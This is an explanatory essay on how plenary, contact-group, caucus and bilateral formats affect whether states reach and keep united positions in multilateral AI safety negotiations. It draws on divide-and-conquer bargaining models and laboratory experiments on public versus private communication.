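# Plenary and small-group formats in multilateral AI safety negotiations

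## What are plenary and small-group formats, and what counts as a united position?

In July 2026, delegates from nearly 170 states met in Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) describes it as the first universal forum on the subject with a General Assembly mandate. In September, the United States and China agreed at a summit in Washington to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026).

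Nobody had asked the Geneva meeting to produce an agreement, so the contrast does not show that two states do better than 170. The meeting's co-chairs closed it with an 18-page summary. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) reports that a second session, in New York in May 2027, is meant to work towards common understandings. Most large negotiations also use both kinds of meeting, and several in between. A conference on climate or trade typically opens with a session where every delegation may speak, then moves to smaller groups that draft text, and relies throughout on private conversations between pairs of delegations. How organisers divide the work among these settings may affect whether states reach a common text on AI safety, and whether groups of states that arrive united stay united. No study appears to have tested this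 directly for AI. The evidence comes mostly from bargaining theory, laboratory experiments and older negotiations, along with the short record of AI meetings held since 2023.

### The main kinds of meeting

The UN's climate change convention (UNFCCC) publishes a guide for the people who chair its meetings, and the guide describes the different formats those meetings take.

A *plenary* is a meeting that every participating state may attend and address. In the climate talks, plenaries are normally public and webcast. States use them to make general statements and, at the end, to adopt decisions. Detailed bargaining takes place outside the plenary, much of it in *contact groups* (which other organisations may call working groups), each of which negotiates a particular agenda item. Every state in the talks may attend a contact group. Observers such as campaign organisations may also attend, unless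 the group's chair or a third of the states present object. Several groups can meet at once, and a delegation of three people cannot attend them all, so attendance falls even though no state is excluded.

Sometimes the chair limits a small group to invited negotiators. The *Glossary of Terms for Negotiators of Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Salpin, Kreilhuber and Mrema, 2007) defines "Friends of the Chair" as a few prominent negotiators whom the chair invites to help develop a consensus proposal on a specific issue. Chairs in the climate talks reserve this *chair's invited group* for the most sensitive questions, often at a critical point in the session. Its meetings do not usually appear on the official programme, and the formal rules of procedure do not apply to them.

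In a *caucus*, the members of one *bloc*, a set of states that try to negotiate as one, meet to settle a common position and strategy before they meet with the other states. The Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries that had 132 members when Salpin and colleagues compiled their glossary, caucuses before and during negotiations. *Bilateral talks* involve two states, or one state and the chair. They are private, and delegates use them for candid exchanges that might resolve a point on which the larger meeting is stuck.

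The names of these formats are less reliable than their definitions. *Multilateral Conferences and Diplomacy*, a glossary for UN delegates, warns that usage differs between organisations. For example, a "friend of the chair" was for decades a single delegate with a task, and some conferences began using the plural for a group only in the 1990s. A "committee of the whole" has the same membership as the full conference, although its name suggests a smaller body.

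### Four features of a format

Describing a meeting by its features is therefore safer. *Format* here means four features: who is present, who selected them, what outsiders can see, and whether the text returns to everyone for approval. The table shows how these usually combine, following climate practice where the UNFCCC guide covers it.

| Meeting | Who is present | Who selects them | What outsiders can see | Does the text return to everyone? |
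|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenary | Any participating state | Each state decides for itself | Usually the whole debate | Everyone is already there, and adopts it there |
| Contact group | Any state that turns up | Each state decides for itself | Often the debate, if nobody objects | Yes, through the body that set the group up |
| Chair's invited group | A few states | The chair, often on the blocs' nominations | Only what the group reports back | Yes |
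| Heads-of-delegation meeting | One lead negotiator per state | Each state names its own | Only what the chair reports back | Yes |
| Caucus | Members of one bloc | The bloc | What the bloc chooses to announce | No; the bloc carries its position into the talks |
| Bilateral talks | Two states, or one and the chair | The two sides | What the two sides choose to announce | Only if it feeds into a wider text |

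A meeting's size and its secrecy are separate things, though people often conflate them. A heads-of-delegation meeting is closed to observers, but it includes the lead negotiator of every state in the talks, which can mean well over a hundred people. A contact group may draw only a dozen delegations and still let campaigners listen. Only two governments took part in the Washington summit, and they bargained in private, but both published statements afterwards (ABC News noted that the Chinese one ran to a page and was light on detail). Outsiders may therefore learn the result of a negotiation without learning who conceded what.

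The difference between a private meeting and a small one matters because effects of having few participants may be mistaken for effects of privacy. Touval (1989), in *Multilateral Negotiation*, observed that delegates posture even after the press and public have left, because the many other representatives and their staff are still an audience. If that is right, excluding the press and public from a hall of 190 delegations removes one reason for grandstanding but leaves another.

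The fourth feature, the return of the text, separates drafting from deciding. Under the UNFCCC guide, no smaller group may take a formal decision. Each group must report to the body that created it, so that every state can review the result and challenge or endorse it. *Negotiating Arenas*, a chapter on the climate talks in *The Organization of Global Negotiations*, quotes the scholar Freymond on how organisers have to balance a large formal "debating society" of sovereign equals with a smaller informal setting, where most of the learning happens and solutions take shape before they reach the plenary.

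### Membership and decision rules are separate choices

Format is also easy to confuse with membership. *Minilateralism* means making an agreement among a few states from the start, without intending to send it to all the others for approval. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes two recent cases. Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths, had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit. In July, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Either body could debate everything in a public plenary of all its members and still include only a small minority of the world's states. Conversely, all 193 UN members could delegate the drafting of a text to eight of them. A state left out of that drafting group could still read the text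 and reject it, whereas a state outside Pax Silica has no say over its declaration and no obligations under it.

People discussing AI diplomacy often confuse limiting negotiations to fewer countries with dividing a full membership into smaller meetings. Annalena Baerbock, as president of the UN General Assembly, said in Geneva that agreement among 193 member states is "almost impossible". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, called this one of the summit's most honest admissions. Donmez (2026), in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*, reported Baerbock's proposal that countries act together on child protection without waiting for a framework that all 193 accept. Her proposal supports a smaller membership but doesn't address how the 193 should arrange their own meetings when they do negotiate.

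The decision rule is a third choice, and it determines what a reluctant state can do. Under *consensus*, a text passes if no state formally objects, and the chair judges whether the room has reached that point. The climate talks work by consensus largely because states could not agree on a voting rule at their first conference in 1995 and never have since. Consensus allows a few holdouts to delay everyone else. Touval recalls that Romania, Malta and Turkey delayed the close of the 35-nation Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe in 1975 until the others accepted their proposals. Under majority voting, the other states could have outvoted them. A text can also be opened for signature by any state that wishes, in which case a holdout simply doesn't sign. At the New Delhi AI summit of February 2026, 86 countries signed, and the hosts put off publication by a day to collect more names.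 A closed drafting group therefore has to satisfy the most stubborn state that is prepared to object if its text needs consensus, but can proceed without that state if the text is for signature.

### The arithmetic of size

Keeping every state in the room the whole time is impractical, partly because of the number of states. Among *n* states there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 193 states make 193 × 192 / 2 = 18,528 pairs, each of which could clash or strike a bargain. Speaking time grows more slowly but is still a problem. If every state speaks for three minutes, a single round takes 579 minutes, or over nine and a half hours, not counting any replies.

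If eight spokespersons speak for everyone, the number of pairs falls to 28 and the round of speeches to 24 minutes. Touval describes something similar at real conferences. In the UN negotiations on the law of the sea, more than 150 states were sorted into a few principal groups, and the 35 states of the European security conference formed three: East, West and neutral.

Some of the saving is illusory, though, because the members of each bloc must still agree on their spokesperson's instructions. If 193 states form eight blocs of nearly equal size, there are 2,232 pairs of states within the blocs. Adding the 28 pairs of spokespersons gives 2,260, about an eighth of the original number, and almost all of these pairs are inside the blocs. This counts possible relationships; many pairs will have nothing to discuss, and real blocs overlap. Touval likewise argues that even when a conference shrinks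 to two coalitions, the bargaining within each one and the effort to stop members defecting keep it far harder than a negotiation between two states.

### Why many-party talks are not a string of two-party talks

Touval rejects the idea that a multilateral negotiation is just many bilateral ones going on at once, though the pair count might suggest it. Zartman (1994) also rejects it in *International Multilateral Negotiation*, a volume that compares several theories of the subject.

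Touval's main reason is that concessions work differently among many parties. Two parties can trade them, but in a larger group a concession to one state may harm a third, so the ordinary exchange of favours loses much of its meaning. A larger group can also make deals that no pair could make alone. For example, A may want something from B, B something from C, C an action from D, and D something that A can provide. Touval calls this circular barter.

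Zartman puts more weight on roles. In two-party talks, each side knows its opponent from the outset, but a state entering a large negotiation has to find out who its opponents are. A state may drive, organising others towards the result it wants; conduct, seeking an agreement with no stake of its own; defend a single issue; brake, slowing the talks; or cruise, following whoever leads. States can change roles during the talks. Consensus suits this variety because a state with no strong interest can let a text pass by staying silent.

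Some analysts have described trade rounds as bundles of two-party deals, and Touval concedes that much of the communication in any conference runs between pairs. Two states can even settle the substance for everyone, as France and the United States did when they worked out beforehand the understanding on exchange rates that six leaders adopted at Rambouillet in 1975. Pairs therefore do much of the negotiating, but their deals alone don't explain the outcome, since the Franco-American bargain became a Rambouillet agreement only when the other four leaders accepted it.

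### Two levels of unity

A *united position* is a text or demand that all members of a stated set of states support. The set can be all the states in the negotiation or only the members of one bloc, and most confusion about unity comes from not saying which. For a bloc, the relevant quality is *bloc cohesion*, which is how far members keep to the shared position when someone offers them reasons to leave it.

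Unity within blocs and agreement between them can move in opposite directions. In the commodity trade negotiations of the 1970s, the Group of 77 held together well, but Touval cites Robert Rothstein's judgement that its members had become prisoners of their own structure. Any compromise with the rich countries would have reopened the hard-won deal inside the group, so they stayed firm, and wider agreement became less likely. The reverse happened on one issue at the European security conference, when the United States, Britain and France joined the Soviet Union to protect their shared rights as occupying powers in Berlin. They reached agreement across the Cold War divide, but neither camp kept a united front. Touval thinks such cross-cutting interests help a negotiation as a whole, and that rigid blocs suppress them.

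The Geneva dialogue of 2026 is a milder case. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights in the statement of the Group of 77 and China, while Uruguay, a member of the Group of 77, joined the EU and Australia in calling for AI grounded in human rights law. This is hardly a split, since the group didn't oppose that call, but it shows how a bloc can keep a common statement by leaving out issues its members would address differently.

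Four measures make these judgements less subjective. The number of signatories is the easiest to collect, but also the easiest to misread, because weaker texts attract more names. In New Delhi, 86 countries signed a statement that contained no concrete commitments to regulate, as Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026) reported. Under consensus the number is even less informative, because it counts states that stayed silent along with those that support the text enthusiastically. It should therefore be read with a second measure, the strength of the text, which depends on whether it binds anyone and whether it specifies an action, a date and who will check. Vague wording deserves suspicion because negotiators use it on purpose to win over states that would reject anything clearer. Rothstein called the results "counterfeit agreements", though Touval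 thought an imprecise agreement was often better than none.

Reservations are the third measure. A state may allow a text to be adopted while recording that it does not accept some part of it. It may also go further, as the United States did at the 1954 Geneva conference on Indochina, when it declined to join the final declaration and only took note of the agreements. Under Touval's rule, serious reservations can nullify an agreement if they come from states essential to carrying it out, but an agreement can survive reservations from states it does not depend on. By that rule, one reservation from a country that hosts leading developers would probably weaken an AI safety agreement more than twenty from countries that host none.

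The last measure is how often members defect by speaking against their bloc's position, signing a separate deal, or dropping a demand that the bloc still maintains. A lack of defections is weak evidence of cohesion if nobody has tried to split the bloc. Cases are more informative when a member stayed despite a good *outside option*, meaning what it would get by leaving the talks or the bloc, or when another government used divide and conquer, which means breaking a group's joint resistance by dealing with its members separately or unequally.

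## How can separate talks split states that would gain by holding together?

A government may be able to defeat a joint demand by offering the other states far less than the demand is worth to them. Economists have explained why, mostly by studying companies that deal with several customers one at a time. Segal (2003), in *Coordination and discrimination in contracting with externalities*, generalized the problem. One party, the *principal*, makes a separate contract with each of several *agents*, and each contract also affects the agents who did not sign it. Economists call these effects *externalities*. An invented case with three states shows how these effects work.

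### Three states and a demand for inspections

Suppose states A, B and C demand safety inspections from an AI power, meaning a country that hosts leading AI developers. If at least two of them hold out, the demand succeeds and each holdout gets a benefit of 10. If the demand fails, each holdout gets 0. The power meets each state separately and secretly offers it 1 to drop the demand.

A state that expects the other two to refuse will also refuse, because refusing then brings 10 and accepting brings 1. A state that expects the other two to accept will accept, because holding out alone brings 0. All refusing and all accepting are therefore both stable, since no state can gain by changing only its own choice. The states' interests are the same in both outcomes, so which one occurs depends on what they expect of each other. If all three accept, the power has spent 3 to prevent gains worth 30.

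However, an offer of 1 works only on a state that is nearly sure the others will give in. If B thinks that A and C will each refuse with probability *p*, independently, then holding out is worth 10 × [1 − (1 − *p*)²] on average, which exceeds 1 whenever *p* is above about 0.05. An offer of 5 raises that threshold to about 0.29.

Unity is more fragile if success requires all three states. Holding out is then worth only 10*p*², so an offer of 1 tempts any state that thinks each of the others has less than a 0.32 chance of refusing. The power can more reliably split the states by paying A 11. A will accept whatever it expects B and C to do, because 11 is more than the 10 it could gain from unity. B and C then get nothing, and the power has spent 11 to prevent gains worth 30.

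In the earlier paper *Contracting with Externalities*, Segal (1999) traced this kind of waste to each contract's effect on what the other agents would get by refusing. Here, A's deal cuts the value of refusing from 10 to 0 for both B and C. Rasmusen and Ramseyer (1994) reached a similar result in a model of bribery, in which rational legislators accept bribes worth less than what they lose by accepting.

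### What a common room changes

Suppose the three states meet in one room before they answer. Talking should help a great deal if the offer is 1. If A says it will hold out and the others believe it, they hold out too, which gives A good reason to keep its word. If the offer is 11, A can make the same statement, but B and C have little reason to believe it, because A gains by accepting even if they hold out.

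In a common room, states may also learn who has received which offer. This matters because the amount the power must pay to defeat the demand depends heavily on whether it can treat states unequally. The table gives the minimum payment in whole units.

| The power's offers and the states' expectations | Success requires two holdouts | Success requires all three |
|---|---|---|
| Equal offers; each state expects the others to accept | 3 | 3 |
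| Equal offers; the states coordinate on refusing | 33 | 33 |
| Unequal offers; the states may expect anything | 22 | 11 |

The power must pay 22 because B and C can still succeed together after A has left. It therefore has to pay B 11 as well, after which C is alone and needs no payment. In general, if a demand by *n* states needs the support of *k* of them to succeed, the power must buy off *n* − *k* + 1. In this model, a bloc of ten is cheapest to break when it insists on unanimity, because the power needs to buy off only one member. If six members are enough for the bloc to succeed, the power must buy off five.

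Segal (2003) examined two restrictions on the principal: a ban on steering agents towards the outcome it prefers, and a ban on offering them different contracts. Both bans reduce the number of deals if agents become more willing to sign as others sign, but have little or no effect if agents become less willing. The inspection case meets the first condition, since every state that drops the demand makes holding out less attractive for the rest. Segal also found that both bans typically reduce the overall waste. The most-favoured-nation principle in trade law, under which a concession to one member generally goes to all, is roughly equivalent to the ban on different contracts.

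### Cutting communication, paying bribes and threatening penalties

Buying states off is only one way to divide them. In *Divide and Conquer*, Posner, Spier and Vermeule (2009) argue that the phrase "divide and conquer" covers several related mechanisms, which they sort using two standard games. In a *stag hunt*, everyone does best by cooperating, but a player who doubts that the others will cooperate may prefer a safe alternative. The offer of 1 creates a stag hunt among the three states. In a *prisoners' dilemma*, each player gains by defecting whatever the others do, but all are worse off if all defect than if all cooperate. Posner and colleagues have the players repeat this second game indefinitely and add an outsider whom the players' cooperation would harm.

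The outsider can sabotage communication among A, B and C. This changes only what each state expects the others to do, not the payoffs. If the three cannot consult each other, each has to guess what the others will do, and the outsider may need to offer very little to split them. Separate meetings can have this effect unintentionally, for instance when a chair's schedule leaves a bloc no time to caucus between bilateral talks.

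The outsider can split the group with a small bribe to every member, such as the offer of 1, if members doubt that the others will hold together. If the group cannot succeed without a particular member, a large bribe to that member can split it even when no one has such doubts.

The power can also threaten penalties. If it promises to impose a penalty of 11 on any state that holds out, holding out brings −1 even when the demand succeeds, so every state drops the demand. The threat affects a state's choice as a bribe of 11 would, but the power has to pay a bribe when it works and carry out a threat only when it fails. If the states believe its threats, the power can therefore pressure all three while spending almost nothing.

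Breaking up a group isn't always harmful. Posner and colleagues discuss when dividing a group raises overall welfare. One of their applications is antitrust law, where the cooperating group may be a cartel. If the inspections would cost the AI power 50 and bring the three states a combined 30, a payment that stops the inspections leaves the four countries better off in total, though B and C would probably object.

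### Does secrecy help the power?

Some theory suggests that secrecy can hinder a power trying to split a bloc. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, found that divide-and-conquer offers can arise when every agent can see all the offers. They cannot arise when offers are private and agents hold *passive beliefs*, meaning that an agent who receives a surprising offer still assumes the others received the offers it expected them to get.

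A generous payment to one state can win that state over and also show the others that resistance is less likely to succeed. Suppose a demand by three states, A, B and C, succeeds if at least two hold out, and A has openly accepted 11. B now depends entirely on C, and will refuse an offer of 1 only if it thinks C is at least 10% likely to hold out, about twice the probability it needed before. If B never learns of A's deal, this threshold does not rise. If all three states must hold out, secrecy makes no difference, because A's deal defeats the demand whether or not the others know about it.

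Some kinds of uncertainty do help the principal. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of research on incentives, reports a result by Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport that a principal can cut its costs by keeping agents unsure of their place in the order of offers. A power might therefore do best to negotiate in private, announce that states are signing, and conceal how much each one received. A plenary would then help the power if delegations reported only that they had signed, but might help the bloc if they disclosed the terms.

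### Experiments with one party facing several others

In *Naked Exclusion* (2009), Landeo and Spier tested a situation with nearly the same structure as the inspection example. One participant played an established seller and offered buyers contracts that tied them to that seller. If enough buyers signed, a cheaper rival could not profitably enter the market. Buyers did best if they refused and the rival entered, but a buyer who refused while the others signed gained nothing by it. Signing corresponds to dropping the demand, and the rival's entry corresponds to the inspections.

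When sellers had to make all buyers the same offer, letting the buyers talk made exclusion of the rival less likely, and sellers responded with more generous offers. When sellers could make unequal offers, talk led them to use divide-and-conquer offers. With talk allowed, exclusion was more likely when offers could be unequal than when they had to be equal. This is what we would expect from the table of costs. A seller facing isolated buyers can rely on their doubts about each other and has little need to favour anyone, but once the buyers can reassure each other, it has to offer some of them enough to accept whatever the others do.

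Landeo and Spier (2008), in the working-paper version, also found that secret offers reduced the seller's power to exclude the rival profitably, which fits the theory of private offers. Exclusion was more common when a participant playing the seller chose the buyers' payoffs than when the experimenters fixed them. A follow-up, *Exclusive Dealing and Market Foreclosure* (Landeo and Spier, 2012), added a participant who played the potential rival and had no decision to make. Letting this participant talk to the buyers helped them coordinate on keeping the market open. An outsider who benefits from a group's unity may therefore help it hold together just by talking to its members.

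Moellers, Normann and Snyder (2017), in *Communication in vertical markets*, compared private and open talk. They recruited 285 people for 16 sessions in Düsseldorf and put them in groups of three, with one supplier and two retailers. In each of 15 rounds, the supplier offered each retailer a quantity of goods for a fixed fee, and each retailer saw only its own offer before accepting or rejecting it. The computer reshuffled the groups before every round, which made it harder to build a reputation.

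The supplier and two retailers could together earn at most 100, by selling two units at 50 each. Four units would sell for only 18 each. A retailer that paid 40 for one unit would make 10 if its rival also received one, but would lose 22 if the supplier secretly sold the rival three. The supplier lost business because retailers had good reason to distrust its private promises to limit sales.

In some sessions, the participants could not communicate. In others, the supplier exchanged typed messages privately with each retailer, all three shared one open chat, or each participant could choose a private or open channel for every message. The chat lasted 60 or 90 seconds.

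| Average result | No chat | Private chat | Choice of channel | Open chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of rounds in which offers totalled two units | 30% | 48% | 71% | 79% |
| Joint profit of the three firms | 68.3 | 82.5 | 87.4 | 89.5 |
| Supplier's profit | 45.3 | 51.1 | 46.2 | 42.5 |
| Retailers' combined profit | 23.0 | 31.4 | 41.2 | 47.1 |
| Consumers' gain | 39.7 | 34.1 | 22.6 | 17.1 |

Open chat produced the highest joint profit, but the retailers took all of the gain over private chat. Their combined profit rose by half, while the supplier's fell by about a sixth. Moellers and colleagues attribute this shift to bargaining power. Without chat, the supplier makes take-it-or-leave-it offers. Private chat lets each retailer bargain, and in their model open chat weakens the supplier further. A central party might therefore prefer private talks even when open talks would create more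 value overall.

The sessions that let participants choose a channel most resemble a real conference, where delegates move between plenary, corridor and private office. Their results were closer to those of open chat than to those of private chat, so the common channel seems to have kept much of its effect even when private channels were available.

This experiment is a weaker guide to divide and conquer than Landeo and Spier's. A retailer wants its contract less when its rival buys more, whereas a state becomes more willing to drop a demand when others drop it. The retailers also had no joint demand for the supplier to break. The open chat gave them a promise they could check and a better bargaining position. Their situation is closer to that of several states that each want privileged access to a power's AI chips and value it less if everyone else gets the same. Agreement may also come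 at the expense of people outside the talks. Consumers, who had no place in the chat, gained less than half as much in the sessions with open chat as in those without chat.

### The order of approach

A party that meets others separately must also decide whom to meet first. The survey of incentive research summarises Winter's standard answer for a principal that wants to be certain of the result. The first agent must receive enough to agree even if nobody else does, while each later agent needs only enough to agree given that the earlier ones have. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* notes that identical agents therefore receive unequal rewards.

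When agents differ, the total the principal pays depends on the order in which it approaches them. Chan, in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, shows for a large class of cases that the principal should rank agents by a weight, which roughly reflects how much each has at stake, and start with the lowest. Suppose that inspections are worth 5 to A, 10 to B and 20 to C, and that two holdouts are enough to defeat the demand for them. Paying A 6 and B 11 would cost 17, while paying B and C would cost 32. A bloc trying to predict which members will defect should probably look first at those with the least at stake.

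Approaching the members in sequence can weaken them in other ways. *Exploiting Plaintiffs Through Settlement* (Che and Spier, 2007) models a defendant facing several plaintiffs who each have fixed costs of going to court. The plaintiffs settle for less than their claims are jointly worth, and the shortfall is larger when there are more plaintiffs or when the defendant makes its offers in sequence.

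*First They Came for the Others* (Che, Huang and Lim, 2026) models an aggressor that attacks one victim and may later attack another. Fighting together is better for the victims than surrender, but fighting alone is worse. The second victim sees whether the first fights before deciding whether to join, so the two can coordinate. If the second victim knew that it was next, it would join, and the first, expecting help, would fight. Division succeeds only because the second victim is unsure whether it is next.

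The bystander stays out if it puts its chance of being the next victim at or below (*p*₂ℓ + *d*)/ℓ. Here ℓ is the loss from conquest, *d* is the loss from fighting, and *p*₂ is the probability that the aggressor wins against both victims together. If ℓ is 10, *d* is 2 and *p*₂ is 0.3, the threshold is 0.5.

Surprisingly, a higher cost of attacking can make states easier to divide. If attacks are costly or shocking, a bystander may conclude that the aggressor had a special quarrel with the victim. In the simplest version of the model, when the aggressor expects no resistance, the chance that the bystander is next is (1 − *c*)/(1 + *c*), where *c* is the cost of an attack as a fraction of the largest possible prize. At a cost of 0.2, the chance is two in three, and the bystander joins the resistance. At 0.5, it is one in three, and the bystander may stay out, though joint resistance also remains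 possible.

This suggests another use for plenary sessions in AI diplomacy. If a power restricts chip exports to one state that has asked for inspections, the others may attribute the move to an old dispute between the two. If several delegations report similar warnings in plenary, that explanation becomes harder to believe. In the model of Che and colleagues, early victims help to mobilise the others by sending messages that link an attack to a wider campaign, while the attacker benefits from presenting each case as exceptional.

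An organiser who wants unity can also use separate meetings. In *Sequencing to Build Coalitions* (1996), the negotiation scholar James Sebenius advises coalition-builders to work backwards. They identify the party whose agreement is essential but hard to get, ask whose prior agreement would most influence that party, and repeat the question until it leads to someone they can approach now. The United States followed this kind of order before the 1991 Gulf War. It obtained the UN Security Council's authorisation for force in November 1990 and went to Congress in January, when voting no meant opposing a coalition that already existed.

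In the inspection example, an organiser could begin by persuading A to commit publicly to holding out. If two holdouts are enough, B and C can each be sure of getting 10 by joining A, so they have no reason to accept the offer of 1. If success requires all three, the organiser also needs B's public commitment before C can safely join. The organiser could protect A from the risk of going first by promising it 1 if the others desert, and pays nothing if the plan works. These steps do not stop a power that is willing to offer 11, because that is more than the 10 a state gets by holding out.

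### Do the assumptions hold for states?

The models assume that the power can pay for what it wants. States make side payments through aid, market access, export licences and security guarantees, and some members of the Like Minded Group, a coalition of developing countries in trade talks, accepted separate concessions around the Doha conference of 2001. But bloc members can pay each other too. If success requires all three states and the power offers A 11, B and C can each give A 1 to stay, which leaves A with 12 and each of them with 9. B and C would give up to 20 between them to keep A, so the power might have to offer more than 30. This works only if B and C learn of the offer in time and believe A, which has an obvious reason to exaggerate.

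The example also assumes that only the states that held out benefit from inspections. If inspections prevent accidents, every state benefits, including any that dropped the demand. Suppose again that two holdouts are enough for the demand to succeed. A state that expects the other two to hold out can now take the offer of 1 and still receive 10 from their success. The demand may succeed, but the three states are no longer united. The power can also exploit A's confidence that the others will hold out by paying A 1 and then paying B 11, defeating the demand at a total of 12 instead of 22.

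States are generally more likely to hold together when they deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose that success requires all three states and gives each of them 10, and that the power pays 11 to a state that leaves alone but only 1 to each if several leave. This is a prisoners' dilemma: each state gains by leaving, but if all three leave, each gets 1 instead of 10. If they face the same choice every year, and one departure ends cooperation for good, a state can get 10 every year by staying, or 11 once and 1 every year afterwards by leaving. Staying is at least as good if the state values next year's payoff at a tenth or more of this year's. If the power offers a single prize of 60, the state has to value next year's payoff at about 85% or more of this year's. Repetition therefore protects a bloc better against small offers than against an exceptional one, and a government that expects the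 next few years of AI development to be decisive may see any large offer as exceptional.

The assumption that fits states worst is that promises are binding. In the laboratory, the software carried out every contract participants accepted. No court can reliably make an AI power deliver the technology it promised A, and the power has less reason to deliver it once the bloc has collapsed. If A is certain of 10 from unity, it would find an offer of 11 attractive only if it thought the power was more than 91% likely to deliver. The power can solve this by delivering the technology in advance, but A might then take it and rejoin the others.

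The bloc's promises are just as hard to enforce. Its members can help by penalizing any state that leaves. A penalty of 2 reduces an offer of 11 to 9, which is less than A gets by staying. Che and colleagues find that collective-defence treaties work this way, by making states worse off if they stand aside. Neutrality and non-aggression arrangements can have the opposite effect, because they reassure the state that stays out and leave the first target exposed.

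## What happens in experiments when bargaining is public or private?

In the experiments described so far, one participant, such as a seller or a supplier, dealt with several others who could not make proposals to the group. But when states negotiate a common text, any of them may draft it, and the rest can vote, object or decline to sign. Economists study this kind of bargaining with a game in which a randomly chosen player makes a proposal and the players vote on it. Several teams have varied who can talk to whom before the vote.

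### The Baron–Ferejohn game

David Baron and John Ferejohn published the game in 1989 as a model of a legislature dividing a budget. It has four steps:

1. A random draw makes one member the proposer.
2. The proposer suggests how to divide the budget among all the members.
3. Everyone votes, including the proposer.
4. If enough members vote yes, they receive their shares and the game ends. If not, the budget shrinks and the game returns to the first step.

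Suppose five players divide 250 tokens and each failed vote destroys 20% of what is left. A voter compares the offer with what they expect to get if it is rejected. After one rejection, 200 tokens remain, and since nobody knows who will propose next, all five players are in the same position. Each can expect 200 / 5 = 40 tokens on average, so a player who cares only about money will vote for an offer of 40 and against an offer of 39.

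Under majority rule, the proposer needs two votes besides their own, so they pay 40 to each of two partners, keep 170 and give the other two players nothing. Under unanimity, the proposer has to pay 40 to each of the other four players and keeps 90. In general, if *q* of *N* players must vote yes and a fraction δ of the budget survives each delay, each partner gets δ/*N* of the budget and the proposer keeps the remaining 1 − (*q* − 1)δ/*N*.

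A proposer has to offer 40 tokens for a vote under both rules because a player who votes no can expect the same average amount in the next round. Under majority rule, that player risks getting nothing but would keep more as proposer. A one-in-five chance of keeping 170 tokens and a two-in-five chance of receiving 40 average 50. Under unanimity, a one-in-five chance of keeping 90 and a four-in-five chance of receiving 40 also average 50. Tokens in the next round are worth 80% as much, so the player would accept 40 now.

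These predictions assume that players ignore how others behaved in earlier rounds. Without that assumption, many other divisions are possible. The predictions also give conversation no role. A voter might promise to accept 30 in return for a place in the winning group. But when the vote comes, the voter would do better to reject 30 and wait for an expected 40, so the proposer has no reason to believe the promise. In the laboratory, however, talking changed the results a great deal.

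### Bidding for a place under majority rule

Agranov and Tergiman (2014), in *Communication in multilateral bargaining*, ran the five-player game under majority rule with students in Los Angeles. In some sessions, players could not communicate. In others, they could type messages between the draw and the proposal, and send each one to one player, several or all. Each person played 15 games, in a new group each time.

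In the last five games, proposers whose plans passed at the first vote kept 110 tokens on average without chat and 144 with it. Proposers without chat had to guess how little each voter would accept, but in 93% of the late conversations with chat, at least one voter named a price. Over the whole experiment, a voter usually raised the subject. In one typical exchange, three voters separately offered the proposer their votes for 50, 40 and 50 tokens. Voters could have used the common channel to agree on a minimum price, but they sent more than 90% of their messages about prices privately. Practice had no comparable effect. In a session of 30 games without chat, proposers still kept only about 105 tokens.

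*Communication in legislative bargaining* (Baranski and Kagel, 2015) found the same pattern among three players dividing $30, a sum that did not shrink after a failed vote. In theory, the proposer keeps $20. In the later rounds, proposers kept $14.60 on average when nobody could talk and $19.00 when they could talk privately with each voter. Voters offered to accept less for themselves, and by the second round, in nearly nine out of ten groups, at least one voter was also asking the proposer to give the other voter nothing. But proposers were wary of very low bids. They almost always passed over a voter who offered to accept $3 or less if the other voter had asked for more, and voters were in fact more likely to go back on very low bids.

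In two further sessions, Baranski and Kagel also let voters write to each other and to the whole group. Proposers' average payoff fell to $17.60, but the difference is statistically weak, and only 27 people took part in these sessions. Voters could still message the proposer privately, so the sessions tested the effect of adding channels, not of making all communication public.

In 42% of the last five rounds, the voters used their new link to discuss blocking the proposal, usually by rejecting it and then splitting the $30 evenly between themselves. Most of these pacts collapsed because one voter accepted the proposer's offer, which averaged $12.10. A voter who held out could get $15, but only if one of the two allies was drawn next and kept to the deal. As in the example of three states demanding inspections, a good enough offer to one member could break a pact even though the members could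 talk to each other.

### Closing the private channel

Agranov and Tergiman's players chose their own channels, so their results can't separate the effect of privacy from the effect of talking at all. Baron, Bowen and Nunnari (2016), in *Durable Coalitions and Communication*, separated the two effects. They put 120 Columbia University students into three-member committees that divided 60 tokens, worth $3, by majority vote. In two sessions, members could not communicate. In another two, they could write only to the whole committee. In the remaining two, they could write only to one member at a time, and the third member did not know that a message had been sent. Every member saw the final proposal and how each person voted, so only the conversation beforehand could be secret.

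In this version of the game, bargaining can continue after an agreement, and each period's division becomes the status quo for the next. A new random draw then picks the proposer, and if the new proposal fails, everyone receives the same share as before. The game has an 80% chance of continuing after each period.

Two members who take 30 tokens each can therefore keep the third out indefinitely by voting down every change. The third member's best hope is to become the proposer and offer one of the pair more, say 35 tokens. A member who accepts gains five tokens now but may be left out of a later deal. Theorists call this worry the fear of exclusion, and it can keep a pair together even though members can't sign binding contracts.

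| Result in the last three of four games | No talk | Public talk only | Private talk only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every member gets at least 10 tokens | 71% | 95% | 45% |
| Every member gets exactly 20 tokens | 49% | 90% | 31% |
| Two members share most of the tokens | 27% | 4% | 51% |
| One member gets at least 50 tokens | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| Chance that a three-way division continues unchanged into the next period | 68% | 93% | 69% |
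| Chance that a two-way division continues unchanged into the next period | 17% | 0% (only seven cases) | 58% |

Public talk led committees to give everyone a share, while private talk led them to form pairs. Private talk made two-member coalitions last about two periods longer but had no effect on three-member ones. Public talk made three-member coalitions last about three periods longer. This last effect is less secure than the others because it disappears when Baron and colleagues include the first game, in which people were still learning. The difference in who received a share remains when that game is included.

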